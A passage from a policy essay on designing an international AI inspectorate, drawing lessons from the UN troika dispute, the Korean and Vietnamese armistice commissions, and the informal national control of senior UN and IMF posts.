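Khrushchev objected to having any single Secretary-General, not just Hammarskjöld. He told the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Hammarskjöld was far from the worst candidate and that the West could have chosen him as its own member of the three. The Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960) shows him asking why socialist countries should accept an official who obeyed Washington when Washington would never accept one who served them. In the speech recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), he said that the Soviets would consider a communist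 Secretary-General impartial, but that the West would understandably not trust one.

Western governments wanted an international army to keep the peace after disarmament, and Khrushchev also objected to letting its use depend on one person's conscience. He answered the charge that three heads would paralyse the UN by saying that their job would be to find decisions that took account of all three groups. He added that a decision that served only one group would be unrealistic, because that group could no longer impose it on the others.

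This argument is serious when applied to sending troops, which may achieve little if a great power resists, but it is much weaker when applied to an inspectorate's technical findings. Three officials cannot make a power reading from a data centre more accurate by agreeing on a version that suits all their governments.

Hammarskjöld's (1961) Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, was his fullest answer to Khrushchev's remark that there are neutral countries but no neutral men. If that were true, Hammarskjöld argued, governments would have to give up the idea of a permanent staff that acts for all of them and go back to where they had been in 1919. The founders of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had first considered a secretariat run by nine national secretaries, each with a staff from home. The League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, instead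 built a single staff whose members served only the League.

Two weeks after the lecture, Hammarskjöld told journalists that a person who is not neutral can still act neutrally if they have integrity. In the lecture, he acknowledged that his office was more exposed than Drummond's had been, because the UN Charter allows governments to give the Secretary-General political tasks. An AI inspectorate could reduce that exposure by leaving verdicts and penalties to the Board. Its head would not have to decide whose side to take in a civil war, but would still make contestable choices, such as which anomaly to investigate first.

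Khrushchev had hoped that neutral states would support the troika, which would have given them a third of the executive. When they spoke, Nasser agreed that the UN was working against Lumumba but did not endorse the plan. He said a Secretary-General's conduct depends on the powers governments grant and the people who carry out the decisions. TIME reported that surprisingly few neutral states supported the troika, having seen what vetoes did elsewhere. U Thant, Burma's ambassador, attacked it as a device to weaken the UN.

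### The settlement on U Thant

Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, which forced the governments to choose. The Soviet Union soon offered a compromise, according to *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*, an Associated Press report in Papers Past. One person would run the Secretariat until April 1963 with a Soviet deputy, an American deputy and a third from Asia or Africa. The deputies would have no veto, but the head would have to "seek to achieve mutual agreement" with them on major questions. American diplomats feared that Moscow would later interpret those words as a veto.

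The final settlement was simpler. The chapter *U Thant*, from a history of the UN Secretariat, describes a meeting at which Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko said his government would not insist on the troika if the next Secretary-General came from a non-Western country. The General Assembly appointed Thant as acting Secretary-General in November 1961, with the Security Council's unanimous support.

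Governments then argued about how many senior advisers Thant should have and from which blocs. The Soviet Union wanted the Security Council to agree on the numbers and even the names. Thant refused to take orders on appointments, and the Soviet Union eventually let him choose his own advisers after consulting everyone. He named eight, including an American, a Soviet citizen and a Czechoslovak. They met about once a month, but within a year he had quietly let the meetings lapse. When his reappointment came up in 1966, the Soviet Union asked for a new advisory board with a Soviet member. Thant, who had said he did not want another term, refused the board and kept full control of his senior appointments.

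The settlement suggests that a rival power can accept a single head if it trusts the person and the process. Coming from a neutral country was not enough, since Hammarskjöld's Sweden was neutral too. But Thant already had good relations with both Washington and Moscow, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed him. An AI inspectorate that gave neither power a veto would need another way to win that trust, such as naming its first head in the treaty.

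### The argument for co-heads

The MIRI draft keeps a single director-general, and the two co-chairs of the UN's AI panel do not inspect anyone. The argument for an American and a Chinese co-head depends on each power trusting its own citizen, on a joint signature making findings credible, and on the two officials rarely deadlocking because they will see the same measurements.

A Chinese official inside the inspectorate could, at least at first, credibly assure Beijing that the Americans had not tampered with the meters or invented a reading. But giving that assurance requires only access to the evidence, which a deputy could have without a veto. A government may also trust its citizen only because it expects obedience. If the Chinese co-head signed a well-founded finding against China, Beijing might stop trusting that person just when the arrangement was supposed to be useful.

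A joint signature would make some findings very credible. Few people would doubt a report of a violation in China if a Chinese co-head had freely signed it, but the Chinese co-head would have the most reason to block that finding. Both signatures would be easier to get on a report that cleared both powers or accused a third country, but they would prove less because both governments might want that result. If a signature were missing, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence was poor or one of the co-heads was under orders.

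The premise about deadlock may well be true. The International Joint Commission, which deals with waters along the US-Canadian border, has three members from each country, including a chair from each. Its members have seldom split along national lines in more than a century. But Canada and the United States are close allies, and a dispute over the level of a lake rarely threatens either country's security.

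How often co-heads disagree also matters less than what they disagree about. Suppose an inspectorate drafts 100 reports a year, and only two describe violations. If the co-heads deadlock on those two and agree on the rest, they agree 98% of the time but block every finding of a violation.

A tie-breaking rule could fix this by sending the technical finding to the Board automatically, with both co-heads' comments attached, if they failed to agree within two weeks. Neither could then suppress a finding alone. To stop them from suppressing one together, the rule would have to apply to any finding that lacked two signatures, even if neither had signed. The co-heads would then only comment on the inspectors' findings, and somebody else would have to run the organisation.

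### What a state can do to its own citizens

An American and a Chinese co-head would each be exposed to pressure at home. Barring candidates from both countries would avoid this. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organisation, while also serving as a Chinese vice-minister of public security. In September 2018 he flew to China from France, where Interpol is based, and disappeared. On October 7 the Chinese authorities announced they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery, in a case his wife says was political.

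China's detention of Meng shows that a state can remove an international official without a vote or a hearing in the organisation. It doesn't prove that Beijing punishes such officials for their decisions, because nobody has shown that China detained him over anything he did at Interpol. Interpol kept working because its president mainly chairs meetings, while a secretary general, then Jürgen Stock of Germany, runs the staff. An inspectorate that needed both co-heads to sign its findings would have stopped issuing them on the day its Chinese co-head disappeared. The treaty would at least have to let the other co-head and a substitute from a third country act when a co-head is missing.

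The United States used its hold over its citizens more openly in the 1950s. A Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about communist ties in 1952, and Trygve Lie dismissed several who refused to answer. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or applied to do so. Lie also let FBI agents question staff inside UN headquarters, which Hammarskjöld later stopped. The loyalty programme came close to giving the United States a right to approve the UN's hiring of American citizens. Hammarskjöld recalled in his Oxford lecture that most UN members had refused in 1945 to give governments such a right over their own citizens.

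The head of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was then an American, Luther Evans, a former Librarian of Congress. He refused to renew the contracts of several American employees who would not cooperate with the loyalty investigators. In 1955 the employees won their cases before the same tribunal that later ruled for José Bustani. Evans's nationality may not have been decisive, because Lie, a Norwegian, had also given way. A head from a third country is safer from arrest at home but can still yield to a powerful member.

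Legal immunity gives officials only limited protection against their own government. Jacobson and Stein cite the legal scholar Wilfred Jenks, who thought international officials need protection from their own state at least as much as from any other. Yet the test-ban negotiators agreed on rules that would have let a state deny its own citizens on the staff most of the usual privileges, though they would have kept immunity for their official acts and some help with currency exchange. Jacobson and Stein speculate that the Americans had the US Senate in mind when they drafted this limit.

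An AI treaty could offer more protection by making officials' immunity apply in their own countries and continue after they leave office. Even this would not have covered Meng, since China charged him with taking bribes rather than with an official act. Broader immunity would protect corrupt officials, unless the inspectorate could waive it after an independent panel had examined the evidence.

### A head with two deputies

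A third-country head with an American and a Chinese deputy would keep most of the advantages of co-heads. Each power would have someone who could check that the evidence was real. If the Chinese deputy read a finding against China and raised no technical objection, the finding would be more credible, though less so than if the deputy had signed it. The arrangement has a loose precedent in the five deputies that the test-ban negotiators accepted in 1960, before the Soviet Union changed its position.

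The treaty would have to define the deputies' role narrowly. It could give them a week to attach written objections to a draft finding, after which the head could release it. It should not require the head to get their agreement, because of the same problem that worried American diplomats in 1961. A deputy who was ill, under arrest or ordered by their government to stay away could then not hold up the release. Neither deputy should take over when the head leaves, so that neither side gains from a vacancy. The 1960 plan handled this with a first deputy from an uncommitted country.

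Choosing the deputies would be as hard as it was in Geneva. Deputies named by Washington and Beijing would act as their ambassadors, with access to the inspectors' files, but the two governments might not trust deputies whom the head chose freely. Each government could instead nominate five candidates, and the head would pick one from each list. The treaty would also have to stop powerful states from claiming further senior posts by custom.

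The larger risk is that deputies pass on what they learn. An American deputy who could read everything would see the code and training methods of Chinese companies, and a Chinese deputy would see those of American ones. They could do their job with less information, such as the meter readings, the inspectors' reasoning and proof that nobody had altered the data. They would probably also warn their governments about an awkward finding before its release. A short deadline for objections would limit the time those governments had to pressure the head.

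## Commissions balanced between rival blocs in Korea and Indochina

The test-ban powers never created their organisation, but rival sides in a war shared control of an inspecting body three times between 1953 and 1973. They had states friendly to each side supply inspectors, rather than dividing the top job. An AI treaty could copy this by letting the United States and China each name some members of an inspecting commission.

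The three commissions supervised armistices in Korea, Indochina and Vietnam. Korea is the closest match to an AI inspectorate, because American and Chinese troops had fought each other there and the commission was supposed to check both. None of the three kept the parties from rearming, and their voting rules were only partly to blame.

### Two against two in Korea

The Korean armistice of July 27, 1953 was meant to freeze the strength of both armies. USC US-China Institute's *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953) let each side bring in up to 35,000 soldiers a month, but only to replace those who had left. Each side could also replace worn-out weapons piece for piece with others of the same type. These troops and weapons had to pass through five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, some of them inland railway towns.

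The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission watched these ports. The UN Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, named Sweden and Switzerland as members, and North Korea and China named Poland and Czechoslovakia. A nation counted as "neutral" if its forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

Each member state appointed one senior officer. The commission could act only when equal numbers from the two camps were present, so either camp could stop a meeting by staying away. The armistice provided no casting vote or other way to settle a 2–2 split.

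Each camp supplied half the officers in each of the twenty inspection teams. Ten teams were stationed at the ports, and the other ten were mobile and could investigate suspected violations elsewhere. Either army could request such an investigation without the other's consent, which was formally a stronger right than the MIRI draft would give, but the four-nation commission still had to send the team.

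The supervisory commission had to forward its teams' reports at once, without waiting to translate or evaluate them, to the Military Armistice Commission, a joint body of ten officers from the two armies. An officer who disagreed with the rest of a team could report alone, but that report counted as "information only". The armies could take no final action until the four nations had evaluated the team's report, so a deadlock among the four could stall a case even after the inspectors had reported on it.

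The commission had no inspectors of its own. Sweden first sent 75 people and Switzerland 96, while Poland and Czechoslovakia sent 300 each (Jonsson, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, 2006). The Poles and Czechoslovaks brought their own supplies and communications, but the Swedes and Swiss relied on the armies they were inspecting to provide both. The two sides split the commission's operating costs equally.

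### What the teams saw

In the North, the teams had to give two hours' notice before inspecting and could not see original documents. They checked about four trains a week at Manpo, on the Chinese border, and the contents always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. In November 1953 the head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, toured the railway station at Sinuiju with a party of about thirty and found boxes of apples there and scrap metal at a second station. Meanwhile, the UN Command had intelligence that aircraft were entering the North by other routes.

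Jonsson finds that scholars agree about obstruction in the North but disagree about the South. A Swedish military history says that the southern side reported quickly and "probably fairly", but Grafström complained that the UN Command kept careless records of the equipment it moved. From April 1954 the southern side also stopped showing original documents and required the teams to apply before inspecting troop rotations. Around the end of that year, the South Korean police chief urged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave, saying he could not guarantee their safety.

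An early case shows how the 2–2 split worked. In August 1953 North Korea and China asked for an investigation of three prison camps in the South, where they said the UN Command had obstructed a North Korean Red Cross delegation. A mixed team went, but the four nations could not agree on what it had found, so they sent no joint report.

In October the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield in the North because it suspected that North Korea had smuggled in crated jet fighters after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused to send a team, then questioned the wording of the request. When the team finally arrived, it found no crates. The Swiss member asked to see the airfield's flight log to check whether the fighters there had arrived after the armistice, but the base commander refused. Czechoslovakia then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there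 during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign this, and again no report went out.

A different voting rule would have got the team to Uiju sooner but would not have given it access to the flight log. Without the log, an honest majority could have reported only that it could not determine when the aircraft had arrived.

The rules also covered too few places. Grafström thought effective control would need at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. By the end of 1953 the commission had used only four of its ten mobile teams, and it later adopted a Swiss proposal to cut the total to six.

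### The end of inspections in Korea

The Swedish and Swiss governments soon wanted to leave the commission. Sweden told the UN in December 1954 that a small country could not keep so many qualified people on a task they were unable to perform. The United States pressed both countries to withdraw, but they refused because leaving on American terms would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union. Naming friendly states therefore did not give Washington control of them, even when they shared its opinion of the commission.

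On May 31, 1956, the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South, citing northern violations and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members. As evidence, it noted that it had filed 1,969 reports on combat equipment, while the North had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. The difference was suggestive, but the number of reports does not measure how many weapons arrived. The UN Command also did not mention the restrictions it had itself imposed since 1954.

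All four nations agreed to withdraw their teams temporarily but insisted that their legal status had not changed. Inspections ended on both sides in June. Jonsson considers the suspension a breach of the armistice, which the two sides could amend only by mutual agreement.

On June 21, 1957, the UN Command announced that it would stop observing the ban on new weapons until the military balance was restored. American commanders had wanted this since at least January 1955, but officials in Washington had struggled to prove the northern violations that would justify it. An effective commission might have supplied the proof, or shown that the accusation was exaggerated. In January 1958 the United States deployed nuclear-armed missiles and artillery in South Korea.

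Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the commission to condemn the 1957 decision. Sweden and Switzerland said that the matter was outside its mandate and that it could not speak for both sides unless its members agreed. This time the split protected the United States, because the commission said nothing about the end of the rule it had been created to check.

The commission kept evaluating reports on troop numbers, with a much smaller staff. The communist governments of Czechoslovakia and Poland fell in 1989, and North Korea did not regard their successors as friends. It expelled the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993, when that country split, and the Polish one in 1995. Sweden and Switzerland still keep about five people each on the southern side of the border, and Polish delegates visit through South Korea. A commission whose member states are named in a treaty can lose its balance when one of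 their governments changes.

### India as the deciding member

The 1954 armistice that ended France's war in Indochina avoided an even split between the blocs by giving the International Control Commission three members, Canada, India and Poland, with India in the chair. Clemson University describes them as anti-communist, neutral and communist respectively. Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia each had a separate commission with the same members.

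In Vietnam, the commission decided most questions by majority. If the votes were divided, the chairman's vote was decisive, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954). India, as chair, rarely needed this power, because when Canada and Poland disagreed, whichever side India joined already had two of the three votes.

The commission had to be unanimous on the questions most likely to restart the war: whether one army had refused to move to its agreed zone or had violated the other's territory, waters or airspace. It also had to be unanimous to propose amendments or reduce its own activities. If the members disagreed on one of these questions, the commission had to send a majority report and one or more minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva peace conference, so one member could not suppress a finding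 by withholding consent. When officers on an inspection team disagreed, the team sent each officer's conclusions to the commission.

The three states supplied equal numbers of officers for fixed teams at 14 places and for mobile teams. The mobile teams could move freely near the borders, the coast and the line dividing North from South Vietnam. Elsewhere they needed the agreement of the army that controlled the area. The two sides again shared the costs equally and provided liaison officers and interpreters. If a side ignored the commission, the commission could complain only to the conference governments.

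The commission's first large task was to supervise the movement of civilians between North and South Vietnam, which the agreement allowed for 300 days. Słowiak (2019), in *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam*, reconstructs this work from Polish and Canadian archives. The commission counted 892,876 people going south and 4,269 going north. Northern officials tried to reduce the outflow by withholding travel permits and keeping people away from the inspectors.

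In late 1954 a mobile team toured the area around Phat Diem, a Catholic town in the North. About 440 members of families and 72 nuns came forward to say they wanted to leave. The team's report described the situation as mostly satisfactory, but the team's Canadian officer added comments describing officials who walked ahead of the team and held people back. He had seen the same young man in several demonstrations, in different clothes each time. He also noticed that people who wanted to complain about the local priests reached the team easily, while those who struggled to get through turned out to want to go south.

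Most of these incidents happened too fast for the Indian chairman to see, and Słowiak finds that Indian chairmen usually intervened only when an undeniable violation happened in front of them. The Canadian's comments stayed on record because he could attach them to the report. But the Polish delegation persuaded India to blame local officials instead of the government in Hanoi, and the final report contained only a mild reminder.

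The only neutral member of a commission is the obvious target for pressure, and both camps worked hard to win over India. Warsaw told its delegates not to antagonise the Indians, and Ottawa accepted membership partly because it thought no other Western country could work better with them. Sherwood Lett, the first head of the Canadian delegation, wrote in December 1954 that he could usually predict what Poland would do and was more worried about India.

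The Polish delegates also show the limits of a rule against taking instructions from governments. Słowiak found no evidence that Moscow or Warsaw directed them day to day. They received general instructions and then decided on the spot how best to protect North Vietnam, so a ban on further instructions, like the one for IAEA staff, would have made little difference.

### The 1962 special report

By 1962 North Vietnam was supporting an insurgency in the South, and the United States was sending military advisers and equipment to the southern government. On June 2 the commission sent the co-chairs of the Geneva conference, Britain and the Soviet Union, a special report on both activities. According to a British note in Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament, the commission found that North Vietnam's army had violated four articles of the 1954 agreement, including the duty to respect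 the other side's territory. It also found that South Vietnam had in effect formed a forbidden military alliance with the United States.

Poland dissented, and India wrote a refutation of the dissent the same day. The report became public on June 25. A week later, the State Department published it with the dissent and the refutation.

This voting system worked well. A state friendly to the accused could object but could not stop the other two from reporting their findings, and the report criticised both camps. Even if Poland had successfully invoked the unanimity rule, the 1954 agreement would still have required majority and minority reports.

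But the report changed little. In July a member of Parliament cited it to point out that South Vietnam had persistently denied the commission its right to inspect since December 1961. Britain suggested that the two co-chairs ask North and South to cooperate with the commission again, but a minister replied that the Soviet government had not taken up the suggestion. The Soviet note of July 2 blamed American violations for the situation. Both the reply and the note are printed in Hansard (1962).

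Hanoi and its Polish allies then tried to keep the commission idle. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Ciphergram No. 7237* (1963), a secret Polish cable about talks in Hanoi that May, acknowledged the need to go on "not activating" the commission. In November Ha Van Lau, a North Vietnamese official, accused the commission of following American orders through its Indian delegate. Chodorek (1963), a Polish official in Hanoi, reported this to Warsaw and added that Hanoi planned to avoid politics in its approach to the co-chairs and cite only the commission's organisational and financial difficulties.

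Hanoi stopped treating India as neutral after India voted once for a finding that hurt Hanoi, alongside another that hurt Saigon and Washington. India had not become an American ally. A neutral chair on an AI commission should expect the same reaction from the United States or China after its first serious finding against either power.

### Unanimity and public dissent in 1973

The Paris agreement of January 27, 1973, which ended direct American involvement in the Vietnam War, replaced the three-member commission with a four-member International Commission of Control and Supervision. Canada and Indonesia represented the anti-communist side, Hungary and Poland represented the communist side, and the chair rotated. CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (2001) reproduces the agreement and the protocol on the new commission.

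Under the 1973 rules, every report needed the agreement of all four members. If they disagreed, the commission had to forward their separate views to the parties, but these could "not be considered as reports of the Commission", even when three members agreed. Under the 1954 rules, two of the three members could issue an official report on the gravest violations over the third's objection.

Each of the commission's four members had to supply 290 people, 116 of them for support work, for a total of 1,160. The commission's teams could move as "reasonably required", but their investigations depended on the cooperation of the parties concerned, whose liaison officers could accompany them. The four parties that had signed the agreement were the United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the communist Provisional Revolutionary Government in the South. Each of these parties paid 23% of the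 running costs, while each member of the commission paid 2% as well as its own people's salaries.

Canada had spent almost two decades on the earlier commission and did not trust the new one to report honestly. It therefore adopted what its diplomats called an "open mouth" policy. When Hungary and Poland blocked an investigation or a finding, Canadian delegates told journalists what had happened and what their own inspectors had seen.

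This made the veto much less useful, because a blocked finding could still appear in the newspapers. But a Canadian statement was easier to dismiss than a commission report, since one side had openly chosen Canada. Publicity also could not get a team into a place that a party had closed, or stop the fighting. Canada, the commission's most outspoken member, concluded that the commission could not do its job and left at the end of July 1973, after six months. Iran replaced it. The commission ended when North Vietnamese troops captured Saigon in 1975.

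The table compares the rules of the three commissions.

| | Korea, 1953 | Vietnam, 1954 | Vietnam, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Sweden and Switzerland; Poland and Czechoslovakia | Canada; India; Poland | Canada and Indonesia; Hungary and Poland |
| Agreement needed for a finding | No way to settle a 2–2 split | Two of three on most questions, all three on the gravest | All four |
| What happened to a disagreement | No joint report; one officer's report was "information only" | Majority and minority reports on the gravest questions | Separate views without the status of a report |
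| Who supplied the inspectors | The four member states | The three member states | The four member states |
| What ended it | Inspections stopped in 1956; a small mission remains | The 1973 agreement replaced it | The fall of South Vietnam |

### Votes, closed doors and rearmament

An even number of members makes deadlock likely, and majority voting does little to prevent it. A four-member commission needs three votes for a majority, so each pair can still block the other. Unlike under unanimity, though, a decision can pass if one member breaks with its partner. A three-member commission avoids the deadlock, but the two rival blocs' members can together outvote the neutral one, as in a three-person directorate.

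The voting rule clearly caused some of the failures. In 1953, the four-nation commission in Korea had evidence from a mixed team about the prison camps and still issued nothing. In Vietnam in 1973, the unanimity rule gave Hungary and Poland a veto even over what counted as a report.

Denied access caused other failures. The port teams in North Korea could not have reported much even if they had always agreed, because their hosts chose which trains they saw. Voting did not cause the closure of South Vietnam to inspectors from December 1961, since the commission had a working majority and used it to complain.

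The two causes often reinforced each other. In January 1955 the commission in Vietnam wanted to investigate trouble at Ba Lang, a northern fishing town where refugees had gathered. A northern liaison officer delayed the team until January 3, and armed guards then kept it in the provincial capital until January 8. By then troops had arrested more than 200 people. The Polish member later got the team to put part of the blame on the French, who had sent a ship. In another case, the French asked for protection for 4,000 of their former irregular fighters, whom the northern army was attacking. The Polish delegation, which needed no veto to cause a delay, reported home that it had dragged out the discussion to give its "friends" time to finish the job.

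Better voting rules and better access would not have prevented the decisions of 1956 and 1957 in Korea. The UN Command openly wanted modern weapons, and North Korea had been building up its forces. A commission that detected every arms shipment might have made the UN Command's complaint more credible or given it less excuse, but it would have had no means of stopping either army.

Suspicions that the other side was cheating also did more harm because nobody could confirm them. Fred Iklé, an American scholar of negotiation whom Jonsson cites, called the commission in Korea "worse than useless" to the United States. In his view, it could do nothing about the northern build-up, while the rules it supervised held back the American response. His account leaves out the southern restrictions, but if inspectors cannot report on one side, a treaty does bind mainly the side that observes it.

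Member governments chose and paid every inspector on these commissions and could recall any of them, so the commissions' record doesn't show what a staff of their own would have achieved. Each team was divided along the same lines as the commission above it. Polish officers in Vietnam usually travelled with Polish translators, partly because few of the officers spoke English or French and partly so that officers and translators could watch each other. The IAEA's inspectors also come from rival countries, but they work for one Secretariat, and a team can report a measurement without having equal numbers from each camp.

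### The case for balanced commissions

Supporters of such commissions can argue that the alternative was often no inspection and perhaps no armistice. The armies in Korea had been negotiating for two years. According to Iklé, American negotiators considered the supervisory commission essential to the agreement. A 1953 United Nations document listed supervision and inspection among the safeguards against renewed fighting. Neither side would have accepted a commission that its enemy controlled, and each could tell its public that this one included friendly countries.

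The 1954 agreement gave the communist side one of the commission's three members, with a neutral chair, and both armies signed it. This suggests that agreement didn't depend on giving each side a veto over findings.

Although the commission's reports were bland, the inspectors' presence had some effect, especially at first. Słowiak finds that both Vietnamese governments wanted to avoid bad publicity, and that northern officials often let people leave simply because international observers had arrived. After a mobile team visited Phat Diem earlier in the autumn of 1954, the local authorities took 8,268 people by motorboat to the French evacuation zone.

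In Korea, both sides came to value the commission once it no longer inspected them. A Swedish officer reported in 1958 that North Korean and Chinese officers had privately called it the only obstacle to a new war. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, whose government had wanted to expel it, publicly recognised the work of its Swedish and Swiss members in 1959. The commission kept a neutral presence near the border and showed that the armistice was still in force.

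This praise is hard to assess. No full-scale war has broken out in Korea since 1953, but American troops, a defence treaty and later nuclear weapons also discouraged one. Both sides had good reasons to keep the commission, which could no longer embarrass them. The North valued it as a platform for propaganda, and the South feared that abolishing it would give the North a victory.

### American-named and Chinese-named members

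The two-against-two model would suit an AI inspectorate badly. If the United States and China each named two members of a commission that had to approve findings, either pair could block a report about its own side, just as either of two co-heads could if both had to sign. If both governments wanted to suppress a finding, there might be no one to dissent, because they would have chosen every member.

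One neutral member, like India in 1962, would help when the powers disagreed but not when they agreed. A commission of five, with one member named by each power and three chosen by other states, would be safer. A finding would need three votes, so the powers' two members could not block it if the other three agreed. The powers could still try to win over one of those three, so the method of choosing them would matter as much as it does for the head.

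The 1954 rule on minority reports is worth copying. A named member could attach a dissent within a fixed time but could not delay the finding, and the other members could answer, as India did. The same rule would let a neutral member outvoted by the rest of the commission put a suppressed measurement on record. Korea's rule that team reports go out before anyone evaluates them is also useful and resembles small-scale default publication. An AI treaty would need to give such reports full status and remove the condition that nobody may act until a divided commission agrees.

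A permanent Secretariat with its own interpreters, vehicles and communications should take the measurements. The named members should not do the inspecting, but should check the evidence afterwards, as the two deputies of a third-country head would. The MIRI draft's joint American and Chinese approval of training runs would instead repeat the Korean team structure in every large data centre.

As a last resort, a member can publicly describe a blocked finding, as Canada did without treaty protection. A veto would be less attractive if the treaty protected the right to do this. The right should cover the fact of the violation and the measurements behind it, but not a company's code. A member that resigns in protest gives up its access, so the treaty should require a resigning member to stay until its replacement arrives.

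Some of the difficulties that inspectors faced in Korea and Vietnam would be smaller for AI. Officers watching a railway station had to be there when the train came in, and two officers could honestly disagree about what they had seen. Sealed meters can record a data centre's power use all day, which leaves less room for dispute about the measurement, though the sides could still disagree about what it means. Some states, such as Kazakhstan, are also less firmly attached to one camp than Poland was in 1954. Looser ties would make a member chosen by one side less predictable, which is an advantage if the aim is honest reporting but may make the powers less willing to rely on that member.

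An AI inspectorate that could visit only declared data centres would still have the weakness of the inspections at Korea's ten ports, where teams at Sinuiju counted apples while aircraft came in elsewhere. Chip makers' records, which had no equivalent in Korea, could help inspectors find undeclared sites.

The argument that inspectors are useful merely by being present is weaker for AI. A few officers at Panmunjom, the armistice village, can show that a ceasefire still holds, because renewed fighting would be obvious to everyone. But officials stationed near a data centre would not learn what its chips were computing just by being there, and other governments might mistake their silence for evidence that both powers were complying.

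## Informal control of senior posts

The armistice commissions in Korea and Vietnam gave each side its seats in writing, but governments can also hold posts that no rule gives them. A reserved post is formally open to every nationality, but by custom the organisation's head fills it with citizens of one country. UN diplomats call this ring-fencing. An AI treaty that barred American and Chinese citizens from leading the inspectorate could still leave one of them in charge of the division that analyses the evidence.

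### How a post becomes reserved

Informal control of a senior post often starts before the head takes office. A candidate needs a government's vote, and the government lets the candidate know which job it wants for one of its citizens. According to Envoy's *Murky Backroom Deals Keep Secretary-General Selection Process in the Shadows*, former candidates say that nobody states the trade outright, but the government makes its red lines clear. If the candidate wins and appoints that citizen, the government proposes another of its citizens when the first one leaves. By the second or third succession, appointing someone from another country looks like taking the job away from that government.

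*Backroom Deals* (Donaldson and Carver, 2026) traced such trades at the UN through more than 40 interviews with former diplomats, candidates and senior officials. Donaldson and Carver wrote it for 1 for 8 Billion, which campaigns for a more open selection of the Secretary-General. PassBlue's *Backroom Deals Behind Secretary-General Candidate Races* (2026) reports that the study describes 13 credible allegations of attempted trades, about half of which apparently succeeded.

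By this account, Kurt Waldheim created a senior post in 1971 and gave it to a Chinese citizen, seemingly so that China would not block him. Kofi Annan gave the peacekeeping job to a French citizen in return for France's support in 1996. In 2006 Britain asked Ban Ki-moon for the political affairs job. That job went to an American, and Britain settled for humanitarian affairs. In 2016 Russia asked António Guterres for a senior post, and Guterres later created a counter-terrorism office headed by a Russian.

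Much of this evidence comes from what officials remember or were willing to tell campaigners. Giving a job to a citizen of a supporting country does not prove that anyone promised it. Candidates can also refuse requests for posts. In 1961, U Thant turned down a French request to make a French citizen his chief of staff, and France dropped it.

Repeated appointments from one country are easier to check. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* lists 30 senior UN posts that more than one citizen of the same country has held since 2007. Americans account for 13 of them and Britons for five. Some entries are weak evidence, since two Indians in a row at a small New York office could be a coincidence. The evidence is stronger for UNICEF, the UN children's fund, whose eight heads have all been American.

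The table gives the best-known examples at the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| Post | Citizens of | Since | Recent holder (year appointed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN political and peacebuilding affairs | United States | 2007 | Rosemary DiCarlo (2018) |
| UN peace operations | France | 1997 | Jean-Pierre Lacroix (2017) |
| UN humanitarian affairs | Britain | 2007 | Tom Fletcher (2024) |
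| UN economic and social affairs | China | 2007 | Li Junhua (2022) |
| UN counter-terrorism | Russia | 2017 | Vladimir Voronkov (2017) |
| World Bank president | United States | 1946 | Ajay Banga (2023) |
| IMF managing director | European countries | 1946 | Kristalina Georgieva (2019) |
| IMF first deputy managing director | United States | 1994 | Dan Katz (2025) |
| One other IMF deputy managing director | China | 2011 | Bo Li (2021) |

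The founding treaties of the World Bank and the IMF do not reserve any of these jobs. Katz came to the IMF directly from the US Treasury, where he had been chief of staff. China's post began when the IMF created a deputy position for Zhu Min in 2011, and two more Chinese officials followed him. Creating a post is an easy way to satisfy a new power, because no other state has to give one up.

A country can keep a post that is informally reserved for it even during a serious dispute with other members. Voronkov's contract as head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism was due to expire in June 2023, when most UN members were condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Unmerited* (2023), by Blue Smoke, a group that monitors UN appointments, reported that Russia regarded the job as its own and was allegedly influencing lower-level appointments too. A Russian still ran the office three years later.

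### Hammarskjöld's plan of 1961

The practice is much older than these examples. In May 1960 Dag Hammarskjöld chose Georgy Arkadev to run the department that served the Security Council. Until then, Arkadev had been a deputy head of the Soviet delegation to the UN, according to a press release in the United Nations' *UN-Secretariat matters*.

A year later, a committee of eight experts reviewed the Secretariat's structure. The Soviet Union wanted to divide all the Secretariat's posts equally among Western, communist and neutral states, extending its plan for a three-person head. Experts from Ghana, India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria) proposed keeping one Secretary-General but adding three deputies to represent the world's "main political trends".

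About 30 officials reported directly to Hammarskjöld, which was a practical reason for some change. But three former presidents of the General Assembly had warned that a trio of top officials would tend to become a "directorate of three", according to the committee's working papers in the United Nations' *Reorganisation of Secretariat*.

Hammarskjöld rejected both ideas. *Mr. Hammarskjold, the Charter Law and the Future Role* (Stein, 1962) quotes his reasons for refusing equal thirds. He argued that many states would not want to be labelled as members of a bloc, and that a division by ideology would not provide the wide geographical spread of staff that the UN Charter calls for. He also did not think equal thirds would be fair.

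Hammarskjöld's own plan had 14 assistant secretaries-general, nine for administration and five for political work. Two of the five political posts would go to the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other three to countries outside any bloc, according to The Press' *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration* (1961). Although he had argued strongly for a staff without national loyalties, Hammarskjöld was willing to set aside two senior posts for the superpowers. He died in September, when the General Assembly was due to consider the plan.

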